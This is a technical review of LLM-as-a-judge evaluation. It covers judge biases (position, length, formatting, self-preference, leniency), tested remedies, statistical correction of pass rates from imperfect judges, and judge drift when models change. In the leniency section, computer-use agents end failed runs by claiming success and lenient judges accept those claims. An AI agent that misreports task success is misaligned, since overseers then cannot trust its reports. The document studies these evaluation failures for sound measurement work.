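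## What judge models get wrong, and which remedies work

LLM judges make several systematic errors, including passing outputs that should fail. In most research on these errors, the judge chooses the better of two outputs, but in product tests it usually grades a single output as pass or fail, so a remedy that helps with comparisons may not help a pass/fail judge.

### MT-Bench, where the method began

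*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method. Its MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between answers from six models.

On the first part, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. After seeing GPT-4's reasoning, people who had chosen differently were willing to change their minds in 34% of cases.

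The researchers also tested judges for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. One test for it inserts a rephrased copy of a numbered list above the original, so that the answer makes every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

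A judge may also favour its own outputs (self-preference). Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they had too little data to establish whether judges have this bias.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems, even ones it could solve. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when the judge's prompt included a solution it had written in a separate call.

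### Pairs that isolate one bias

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested nine remedies on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The tests used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 that Soumik constructed. LLMBar is a curated set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

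In most of the constructed pairs neither answer is better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each bias gets a score:

b = P(judge picks the answer with the feature) − P(judge picks the other answer)

If a judge picks the formatted answer in 80 of 100 pairs, picks the plain one in 10 and calls 10 ties, its formatting bias is 0.70. Before any remedy, the results were:

| Bias | The two answers | Score |
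|---|---|---|
| Formatting | The same content in Markdown (headings, bullets, bold) and in plain prose | 0.40 to 0.76 for four judges, 0.10 for GPT-4o |
| Length | A short answer and a padded version, on average 2.8 times as long | 0.24 to 0.44 for Llama and both Gemini models, −0.04 for GPT-4o, −0.12 for Claude |
| Position | Two identical answers | At most 0.04 |
| Self-preference | Answers from two model families | Mixed, with no consistent preference for the judge's own family |

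The formatting bias is the most striking result, but it may not be entirely an error. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version every time, while on creative writing their scores were only 0.25 and 0. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, against 73% to 97% for the four biased judges. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only two people took part and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway human graders too.

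Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, though this was not one of the nine remedies tested. This is easy to do in code and makes sense unless the criterion concerns layout. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the wrong answer has equations and step headings and the correct one is plain text, so a judge that prefers the formatted answer is definitely mistaken. Its remedy is to have the judge criticize its own verdict for bias and then grade again.

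Some recent judge models still have position bias. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on pairs of different answers and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points, and was 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik, who also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, concludes that position bias is now negligible, but that conclusion is based on identical answers, which are a poor test. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges always called a tie on identical answers but were strongly biased when the answers differed slightly.

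The same two papers also disagree about length. *Reliability without Validity* reports correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concludes that length bias has greatly diminished. Those values are suspiciously small, because with about 2,400 pairs, unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance. The method of calculation may have cancelled out real effects. Soumik's padded answers test length bias more directly and suggest that it depends on the model.

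### Reasoning first, and swapping the order

Soumik's simplest remedy has the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Another, swapping, asks for a verdict twice with the answers in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The combined remedy does both and adds a rubric with five criteria. The table gives agreement with the human labels:

| Judge | MT-Bench: none | Reasoning | Swapping | Combined | LLMBar: none | Reasoning | Swapping | Combined |
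|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

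Having judges reason before giving a verdict is a sensible default because it never lowered agreement, although only Claude's gains were statistically significant. It also reduced Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it made four of the five judges choose the padded answer more often. GPT-4o's length bias, for example, rose from −0.04 to 0.26.

Swapping raised every judge's agreement on MT-Bench but lowered it on LLMBar. In Soumik's results, the LLMBar losses from swapping alone range from 1.5 to 11.1 points. The paper's text gives them as 3 to 13 points, but the 13-point loss is Llama's with the combined remedy.

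Swapping the order of the answers has opposite effects on MT-Bench and LLMBar because of ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so for only 3% to 4%. Swapping makes a judge record more ties, some of which match people's ties. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake.

Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs when the order changes. If people call 10 of those 20 a tie, a judge that sees only one order gets about 5 of the 20 right, which is half of the pairs that have a better answer. Swapping gets 10 right. If none of the 20 is a tie, one order gets 10 right and swapping gets none. In general, if t is the share of ties among the reversed pairs, swapping helps when

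t > (1 − t) / 2, or t > 1/3

This also shows that the loss on LLMBar depends on how the study counts ties. A team choosing between two prompts can treat a verdict that reverses when the answers are swapped as "unsure" and ask a person. If it has many pairs, it can instead randomize the order of the answers and ask the judge once per pair, so that position bias averages out.

The best result on MT-Bench was 71.0% agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.549), from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined remedy. It cost about $0.001 per verdict, against $0.015 for Claude with the same remedy. This suggests that Flash was not clearly worse than the most capable models, at a fifteenth of Claude's price. Soumik goes further and presents the result as a cheaper model outperforming them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 76%, and 71.0% is the highest of many results on the same 400 pairs. Agreement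 of 71% is also better than it looks, because people agreed with each other on only 63% of pairs when Zheng and colleagues counted ties.

### Errors that matter for pass/fail grading

A judge that sees only one answer can't have position bias between answers. Formatting and length may still affect its verdict, but Soumik's pairs don't show how often either would turn a fail into a pass. Self-preference could make a pipeline look better after it switches to a model from the judge's own family.

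Leniency, the tendency to pass bad outputs, matters more in pass/fail grading than in comparisons, where it benefits both outputs and largely cancels out. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer and found that the judges wrongly passed three times as many runs as they wrongly failed. They relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success.

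Asking a judge to be strict may not help much. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four judges graded answers to trivia questions and accepted 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. When the researchers told one judge to accept an answer only if it was certain the answer was fully correct, the judge still accepted 68% of all answers from one model and 76% from another.

A stricter cut-off works better. Instead of taking the judge's Yes or No, a team can accept an answer only when the model gives "Yes" a high probability. Getting three of the judges to accept only 35% of answers required cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998. However, one judge then rejected many correct answers, mostly to questions it could answer correctly itself.

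Judging is much easier with a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten judges 600 difficult questions, each with a model's answer and the verified one. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and lowering their reasoning effort made no difference. That accuracy is somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the questions, the verdict counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on, so a mistake shared by nearly all of them would have been scored as correct.

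Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are undeserved passes. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. But a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so even a large shift in leniency may involve just a few answers.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that was given official answers to legal questions wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers it graded and wrongly passed 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but not specific enough. A team that has measured both error rates for its own judge can use them to correct its pass rate, as the next section explains.

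Requiring several judges to agree makes passing harder. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 as a judge called 17 of 50 answers appropriately uncertain when the stricter clinician disagreed. Requiring all four judges in the study to pass an answer roughly halved this number, but one of the four did about as well alone, so a team should try a better single judge before combining several.

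### Different verdicts on the same output

A judge can also give different verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and on one pair 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50.

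Position bias, rather than randomness, could have caused some of the reversals in that 13.6%, because Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers. Clearer cases should need fewer repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly removes only random errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Similarly, if a pass/fail judge always accepts a false claim of success, asking it again won't correct the error.

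### Accuracy and cost

Averaging several scores from a cheap judge model can improve its accuracy considerably. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four responses from 1 to 10 for each of 1,753 examples from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and counted how often the correct response scored highest.

| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
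|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | About 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, both | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, both | 81.5% | About a quarter of GPT-5.4 with eight scores |

The criterion only specified what the judge should focus on, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. Adding one costs almost nothing, so it is the first thing to try. Much of the gain from averaging scores comes from breaking ties, which were counted as errors. When GPT-5.4 gave eight scores instead of one, ties for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of examples. A pass/fail judge wouldn't get this benefit, though it could vote several times on close cases. Averaging three scores gave most of the improvement. Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model was no better value.

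*Reliability without Validity* shows what has changed as models have improved. The table compares judge models' agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench and with objectively correct answers on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses on subjects such as maths and coding. Prices are from April 2026.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
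| GPT-4o (2024) | $2.50 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.441 | 0.687 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | 0.461 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Newer judges are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even with extended reasoning turned off in several of them. They are hardly better at predicting which answers people prefer, probably because people disagree. Price is a weak guide to quality, since GPT-oss 120B costs a sixteenth as much as GPT-4o but did far better on JudgeBench.

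### Law, medicine and mental health

In expert subjects, a judge may lack the knowledge to spot a fault, but specialists also disagree. *BenGER* (2026) compared judges with reviewers who graded answers to German legal problems without seeing each other's marks. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points. GPT-5.4 mini's marks differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points, and its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. This is a good case for using a judge, since a single reviewer might be no closer to the mean.

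This finding applies less well to LLM pipelines. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation between judge and reviewers was 0.76 for answers written by people and 0.62 for answers written by LLMs. The same model, GPT-5.4 mini, also did badly in another legal system. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 26 judges on Thai bar exam essays and found that this model gave uniformly high marks.

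Claims that a judge agrees with experts should also be checked against the reported figures. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and calls the alignment robust. The kappa for predicting the outcome was 0.452, which is usually considered moderate, and correlations on other qualities ranged from 0.453 for factual consistency to 0.770 for the verdict.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and LLM judges compare AI answers to questions from clinical practice. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which AI model was best but not on how the others ranked. The average correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a panel of judges, so combining judges did not help. Such a judge might still help a team pick the best model, but the team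 couldn't rely on it to decide whether an answer is safe.

How well judges agree with experts varies widely by task. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Even within mental health, one judge reached 0.94 on one part of a psychosocial safety rubric, while another reached only 0.48 on counselling responses. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study often disagreed with each other about such responses, so a low correlation may reflect unclear standards as much as a poor judge.

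*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that can identify a complete answer may still miss an unsafe treatment. Many researchers skip expert validation altogether. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies involved no human expert and another 21 involved at most four.

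### Screening judges before experts grade anything

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for eliminating bad judges before asking experts for labels, and try it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models as coaches, from the Granite and Qwen families, on scenarios written by Claude. Five judges then scored 1,200 of the coaches' responses on seven qualities, such as safety and completeness. Three of the judges were open models that a university could run itself, and the other two were the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

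The procedure has six stages:

1. Define the qualities to measure, and leave anything code can check to code.
2. Look for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that give everything the same score.
3. Compare the open judges with the two commercial ones.
4. Check whether a judge favours coaches from its own model family.
5. Check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with experts who have not seen their scores.

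The early stages showed, without expert labels, that Granite-4.2-30B was a poor judge. One coach had produced 35 responses that hit the length limit, and nearly all ended in repeated or unrelated text. Four other judges lowered their relevance scores for these responses by 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite-4.2-30B hardly changed its score, and in some conditions it rated every response as perfectly relevant.

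To test for self-preference, the researchers used Gemma, a judge related to neither coach, as a baseline and checked whether other judges favoured the coach from their own family more than Gemma did. A judge's preference alone would not show bias, because the coach it prefers may be better. No judge met their criterion for bias, though a test with 200 responses per coach could have missed small biases.

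The third stage sets a low bar. On six of the seven qualities, the researchers found no detectable difference between how well two open judges agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. But the commercial judges' scores had a rank correlation with each other of only 0.34 on safety and 0.49 to 0.58 on the other qualities, so an open judge can match that level of agreement and still be unreliable.

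Agreement between judges also doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 responses for invented facts, including 39 that no other judge flagged. It may have caught inventions that the other four missed, or it may have flagged acceptable advice. The scores would be the same either way, so a team that went by the majority could discard either its best judge or its worst.

Adding faults to good answers can create some test cases for a judge without experts having to label them. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a reference answer, so the better version is known in advance, and asks the judge to choose between the two versions in both orders. Like the damaged notes at Abridge, these pairs cover only faults added on purpose, so they can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 flags were right.

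No dental expert has graded the coaches' responses yet. DeShong and colleagues plan to include the 39 disputed flags in the expert review. This is a good use of limited time because an expert's verdict would show whether GPT-6.1 Sol or the other judges were wrong.

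## Estimating a pipeline's true pass rate from an imperfect judge

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of the refund assistant's replies. The shop wants to know what share its support lead would pass, which is the true pass rate. The judge passes some bad replies and fails some good ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. If the support lead grades a sample, the team can estimate how often the judge makes each error and correct the 80% figure.

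### The correction formula

A reply can receive a pass in two ways. Either it is good and the judge recognizes this, or it is bad and the judge misses the fault. Adding the two gives

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The right-hand side equals true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

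If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of replies, the true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. We can check this with 1,000 replies, of which 769 are good and 231 are bad. The judge passes about 731 of the good replies and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. The correction is small here but would be larger for a worse assistant. If only half the replies were good, this judge would pass 62.5% of all replies. When the true pass rate is above about 86%, the judge's pass rate underestimates it instead of overestimating it.

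The judge also makes improvements look smaller, because its pass rate rises only 0.65 points for each point the true pass rate rises. If it passes 84% of a new version's replies, the formula gives a true pass rate of 0.54 / 0.65, or about 83%. A four-point rise in the judge's pass rate therefore corresponds to a rise of about six points in the estimated true pass rate.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

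The team knows the judge's error rates only from the labelled sample. Suppose the support lead grades 100 random replies, passing 77 and failing 23. The judge passes 73 of the 77 and fails 16 of the 23, which gives the rates above. If the judge had passed two more of the bad replies, the estimated specificity would be 61% and the corrected pass rate 73%.

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one approximate variance:

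[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the true rate, n the number of judge verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of bad and good replies in the labelled sample. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With Lee and colleagues' minor adjustments for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the refund assistant is 67% to 86% with 100 labels and 72% to 81% with 400. Both intervals assume an unlimited number of verdicts.

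Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. With 100 labels, going from 1,000 verdicts to an unlimited number narrows the interval from about 20 points wide to 19. The three-point correction is much smaller than that interval, so with 100 labels the difference between 80% and 77% means little.

The correction fails when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The judge then passes good and bad replies equally often, so its score contains no information about the true pass rate, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, the formula greatly magnifies small errors. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

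### Prediction-powered inference

The support lead's 100 grades also give an estimate of the true pass rate without the judge. With 77 passes, the interval is about 69% to 85%, which is narrower than the corrected interval.

Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. For every judge, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected score. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

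The formula does badly here because it uses the labels only to measure the judge. It ignores the fact that 77 of 100 randomly chosen replies were good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use both kinds of information. For a pass rate, their method subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled replies from its score on all replies:

estimate = judge's rate on all replies − (judge's rate on the sample − expert's rate on the sample)

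Suppose the support lead happens to draw an easy sample of 100 replies and passes 80 of them. The judge passes 84 of the same 100 but only 80% of all replies, which suggests that the sample is better than average. The estimate is therefore 80% − (84% − 80%) = 76%, whereas the lead's grades alone would give 80%.

The method's intervals are valid however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make them wider than those from labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

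estimate = expert's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.72 for the refund judge, so the estimate for the easy sample becomes 77%. The table compares the three approaches for the refund assistant, again with unlimited verdicts:

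| Method | 95% interval, 100 labels | 95% interval, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels alone | 69–85% | 73–81% |
| Correction formula | 67–86% | 72–81% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 71–83% | 74–80% |

The gap is larger with worse judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with fewer than 50 labels per pair. Each judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, compared with 1.65 for the refund judge. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, but 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula, making them almost uninformative.

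Chen and colleagues therefore prefer prediction-powered inference, while Lee and colleagues defend the formula. The choice depends on how the team picked the replies to label. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the replies whose pass rate the team wants to know, but the formula only needs the judge's two error rates to be the same in the labeled sample as in those replies.

For example, a team might deliberately collect 50 good and 50 bad replies, since *AI Evals* recommends at least 30 of each for testing a judge. The refund judge would pass about 62.5% of this sample and the expert 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 12.5-point difference from 80% and give 67.5%, which is nearly ten points too low, while the formula would still give 77%.

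### How many labels a judge can save

In the refund example, 53 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 100 labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that, with pass/fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no estimator that is right on average is more precise than tuned prediction-powered inference. The share of labels that method can save is at most ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. For the refund judge, ρ² is 0.47.

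Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better at its task than the model it grades. They define this as a judge that agrees with the expert on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model produces a good one. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half the expert labels, however many outputs it grades. Roughly speaking, if a pipeline fails 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 6% of the time, the judge makes more mistakes than there are failures to count.

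The refund judge becomes less useful for measuring the pass rate as the assistant improves. It now agrees with the support lead on 89% of replies, which is above the assistant's 77% pass rate, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the assistant improved until 95% of its replies were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, agreement would rise to 94%, below the pass rate. The theorem would then apply, and the saving would fall to 27%.

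Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task, for instance when the judge has a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on savings rises from half the labels to three quarters. In their experiments, with models from 2024 and earlier, savings above half were rare. With pass/fail verdicts, they occurred only when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

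### When a new version changes the judge's errors

The 83% estimate for the new version of the refund assistant depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. Suppose the new version writes more confidently, which makes its wrong answers harder to spot and lowers the judge's specificity to 0.60. The same observed pass rate of 84% then gives an estimated true pass rate of (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%.

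| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 77% | 83% | 6 points |
| True rate | 77% | 80% | 3 points |

Correcting with the old rates gives a gain twice as large as the true one, while the gain in the uncorrected scores is only one point off. Because its specificity has fallen, the judge passes another 10% of the bad replies, which adds two points to its score. The formula then divides these two points by 0.65, which turns them into three.

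Lee and colleagues assume that error rates stay fixed because the team uses the same judge and prompt. Li (2026) tested that assumption in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* on 35 coding agents that share the same simple software and differ mainly in the model and its settings. Each agent tried to fix 250 real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined whether it had succeeded. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, saw only the problem and the proposed fix.

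Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The difference between versions, estimated from the judges' raw scores, was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version increased the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

Shifting error rates explain only part of this. The formula also magnified ordinary sampling error because the judges were weak at this task. Two of them accepted about two thirds of a typical agent's failed fixes. In simulations where each judge's error rates were the same for every agent, reusing those rates still made the average error in the estimated pass rate 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, returned only 87% of its verdicts because of an outage, but on those the error in the estimate rose much less, from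 3.5 to 5.2 points.

On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight agents built on different software, though on the same 250 problems. A team that upgrades its model should therefore expect the judge to overrate the new version. After one upgrade, the pass rate fell 0.4 points according to the tests but rose 8 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

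Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the tests. Another model, GPT-5.5, examined a sample of failed fixes that most judges had accepted and disputed the test result in 23% of cases. It disputed results no more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern, but no human engineer has checked.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind after correction with shared error rates (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers and 1.38 on Qwen's.

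Fiedler recommends measuring this sum separately for each model before sharing any labels. A large difference between models is a clear warning against sharing, but shared labels can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were practically equal.

Error rates can also shift because the judge applies a different standard from the reference. Li had GPT-6 Sol grade simulated customer service conversations from a shop. By the official score, which depended only on the final state of the database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. The judge put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The shop's policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, a rule Claude broke constantly and GPT-4o seldom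 did. Nearly a third of the judge's reasons for failing Claude's successful conversations cited that rule. The team has to decide whether such a rule should count before measuring anything, because better statistics can't settle that question.

### Labelling both versions

Rerunning the judge on old labelled replies won't reveal these shifts, because the old replies haven't changed. The team needs some labels on the new version's output. Li recommends drawing random inputs, running both versions on each, and having the expert grade both results. Tuned prediction-powered inference can then combine these grades with the judge's verdicts on all the inputs to estimate the difference in pass rate. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 inputs, because the confidence intervals are too narrow with fewer.

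A judge helps less with estimating the difference between two versions than with estimating a single pass rate. For the coding agents, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled pairs narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same inputs, so the difference depends on the inputs where their results differ, and the judges were less accurate on those.

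Confirming a small improvement takes many labelled pairs by any method. Li calculates that if two versions get different results on a quarter of inputs, a team needs about 778 labelled pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on future inputs. A judge as informative as the typical one in a study of web agents would reduce this to 613. By the same calculation, confirming the refund assistant's three-point gain would take more than 2,000 pairs without a judge. Few shops would pay for that many, but 100 pairs would be enough to rule out a large drop in quality before release.

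## Salesforce and PromptOps: when the judge model or the graders' standard changes

A pass rate can also change when the team replaces the judge, even if the pipeline stays the same. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), who work at Salesforce, call this a business risk in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*. In their example, a product passes every test with one LLM as the judge. Company policy then requires a different LLM, which grades more harshly, and the same product starts to fail.

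*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pass rates can depend on the judge model. Three Claude models graded security reports on a general 1-to-5 scale, and only reports with a 5 passed. Of the same 24 correct reports, Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5%. When the judges answered six specific yes/no questions about each report, each model passed at least 95.8% of them.

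### From one prompt to twenty questions

Nguyen and Ghose also replace the scale with questions, which they build with CheckEval, the method whose yes/no format raised agreement between older judge models. A person chooses the aspects of a quality and writes a starting question for each, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" An LLM adds related questions (are any sentences incomplete?) and narrower ones (are names spelled correctly?), then removes those that overlap or belong to another quality. Lee and colleagues left the choice of aspects to people because LLMs confused qualities such as coherence and fluency.

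Like Abridge's checklist, CheckEval gives every question equal weight. In one of its examples, a chatbot's reply fails the question about staying on topic but still scores 0.88 because it passes seven others, such as those on grammar and jargon.

Nguyen and Ghose therefore add a small model that learns from human scores how much each of the judge's answers should count. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees each trained to reduce the errors left by those before it. The model's only input is the judge's 16 to 24 answers, without the text being judged. It can learn that one "no" matters more than another, or that a "no" matters only in combination with another answer.

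The pipeline also gives an explanation and an interval with each score. The explanation uses SHAP, a method that assigns each question a share of the difference between this score and the average score. A developer can see which answers lowered the score, but if the judge answered a question wrongly, the explanation will still list that answer as a cause. For the interval, the researchers set aside a tenth of the data, measured how far the predictions were from the human scores, and chose a width that should include the human score 90% of the time. If the product needs a 4 to pass and the interval runs from 3 to 5, a person should look at the output.

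### What the rise in agreement means

The researchers tested this on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each graded the summaries five times. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated agreement as one minus the average gap between two scores.

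| | Single prompt with a 1-to-5 score | Questions and trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Agreement between runs of one judge | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On the original scale, the average gap between two judges fell from 0.64 points to 0.16. Agreement also stayed high when the trees had learned from only three of the judges and then received answers from the fourth, as would happen when a company switches judge models.

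The full pipeline came closest to the human scores on all four qualities. Counting "yes" answers to the questions without using the trees did worse than the single prompt on coherence.

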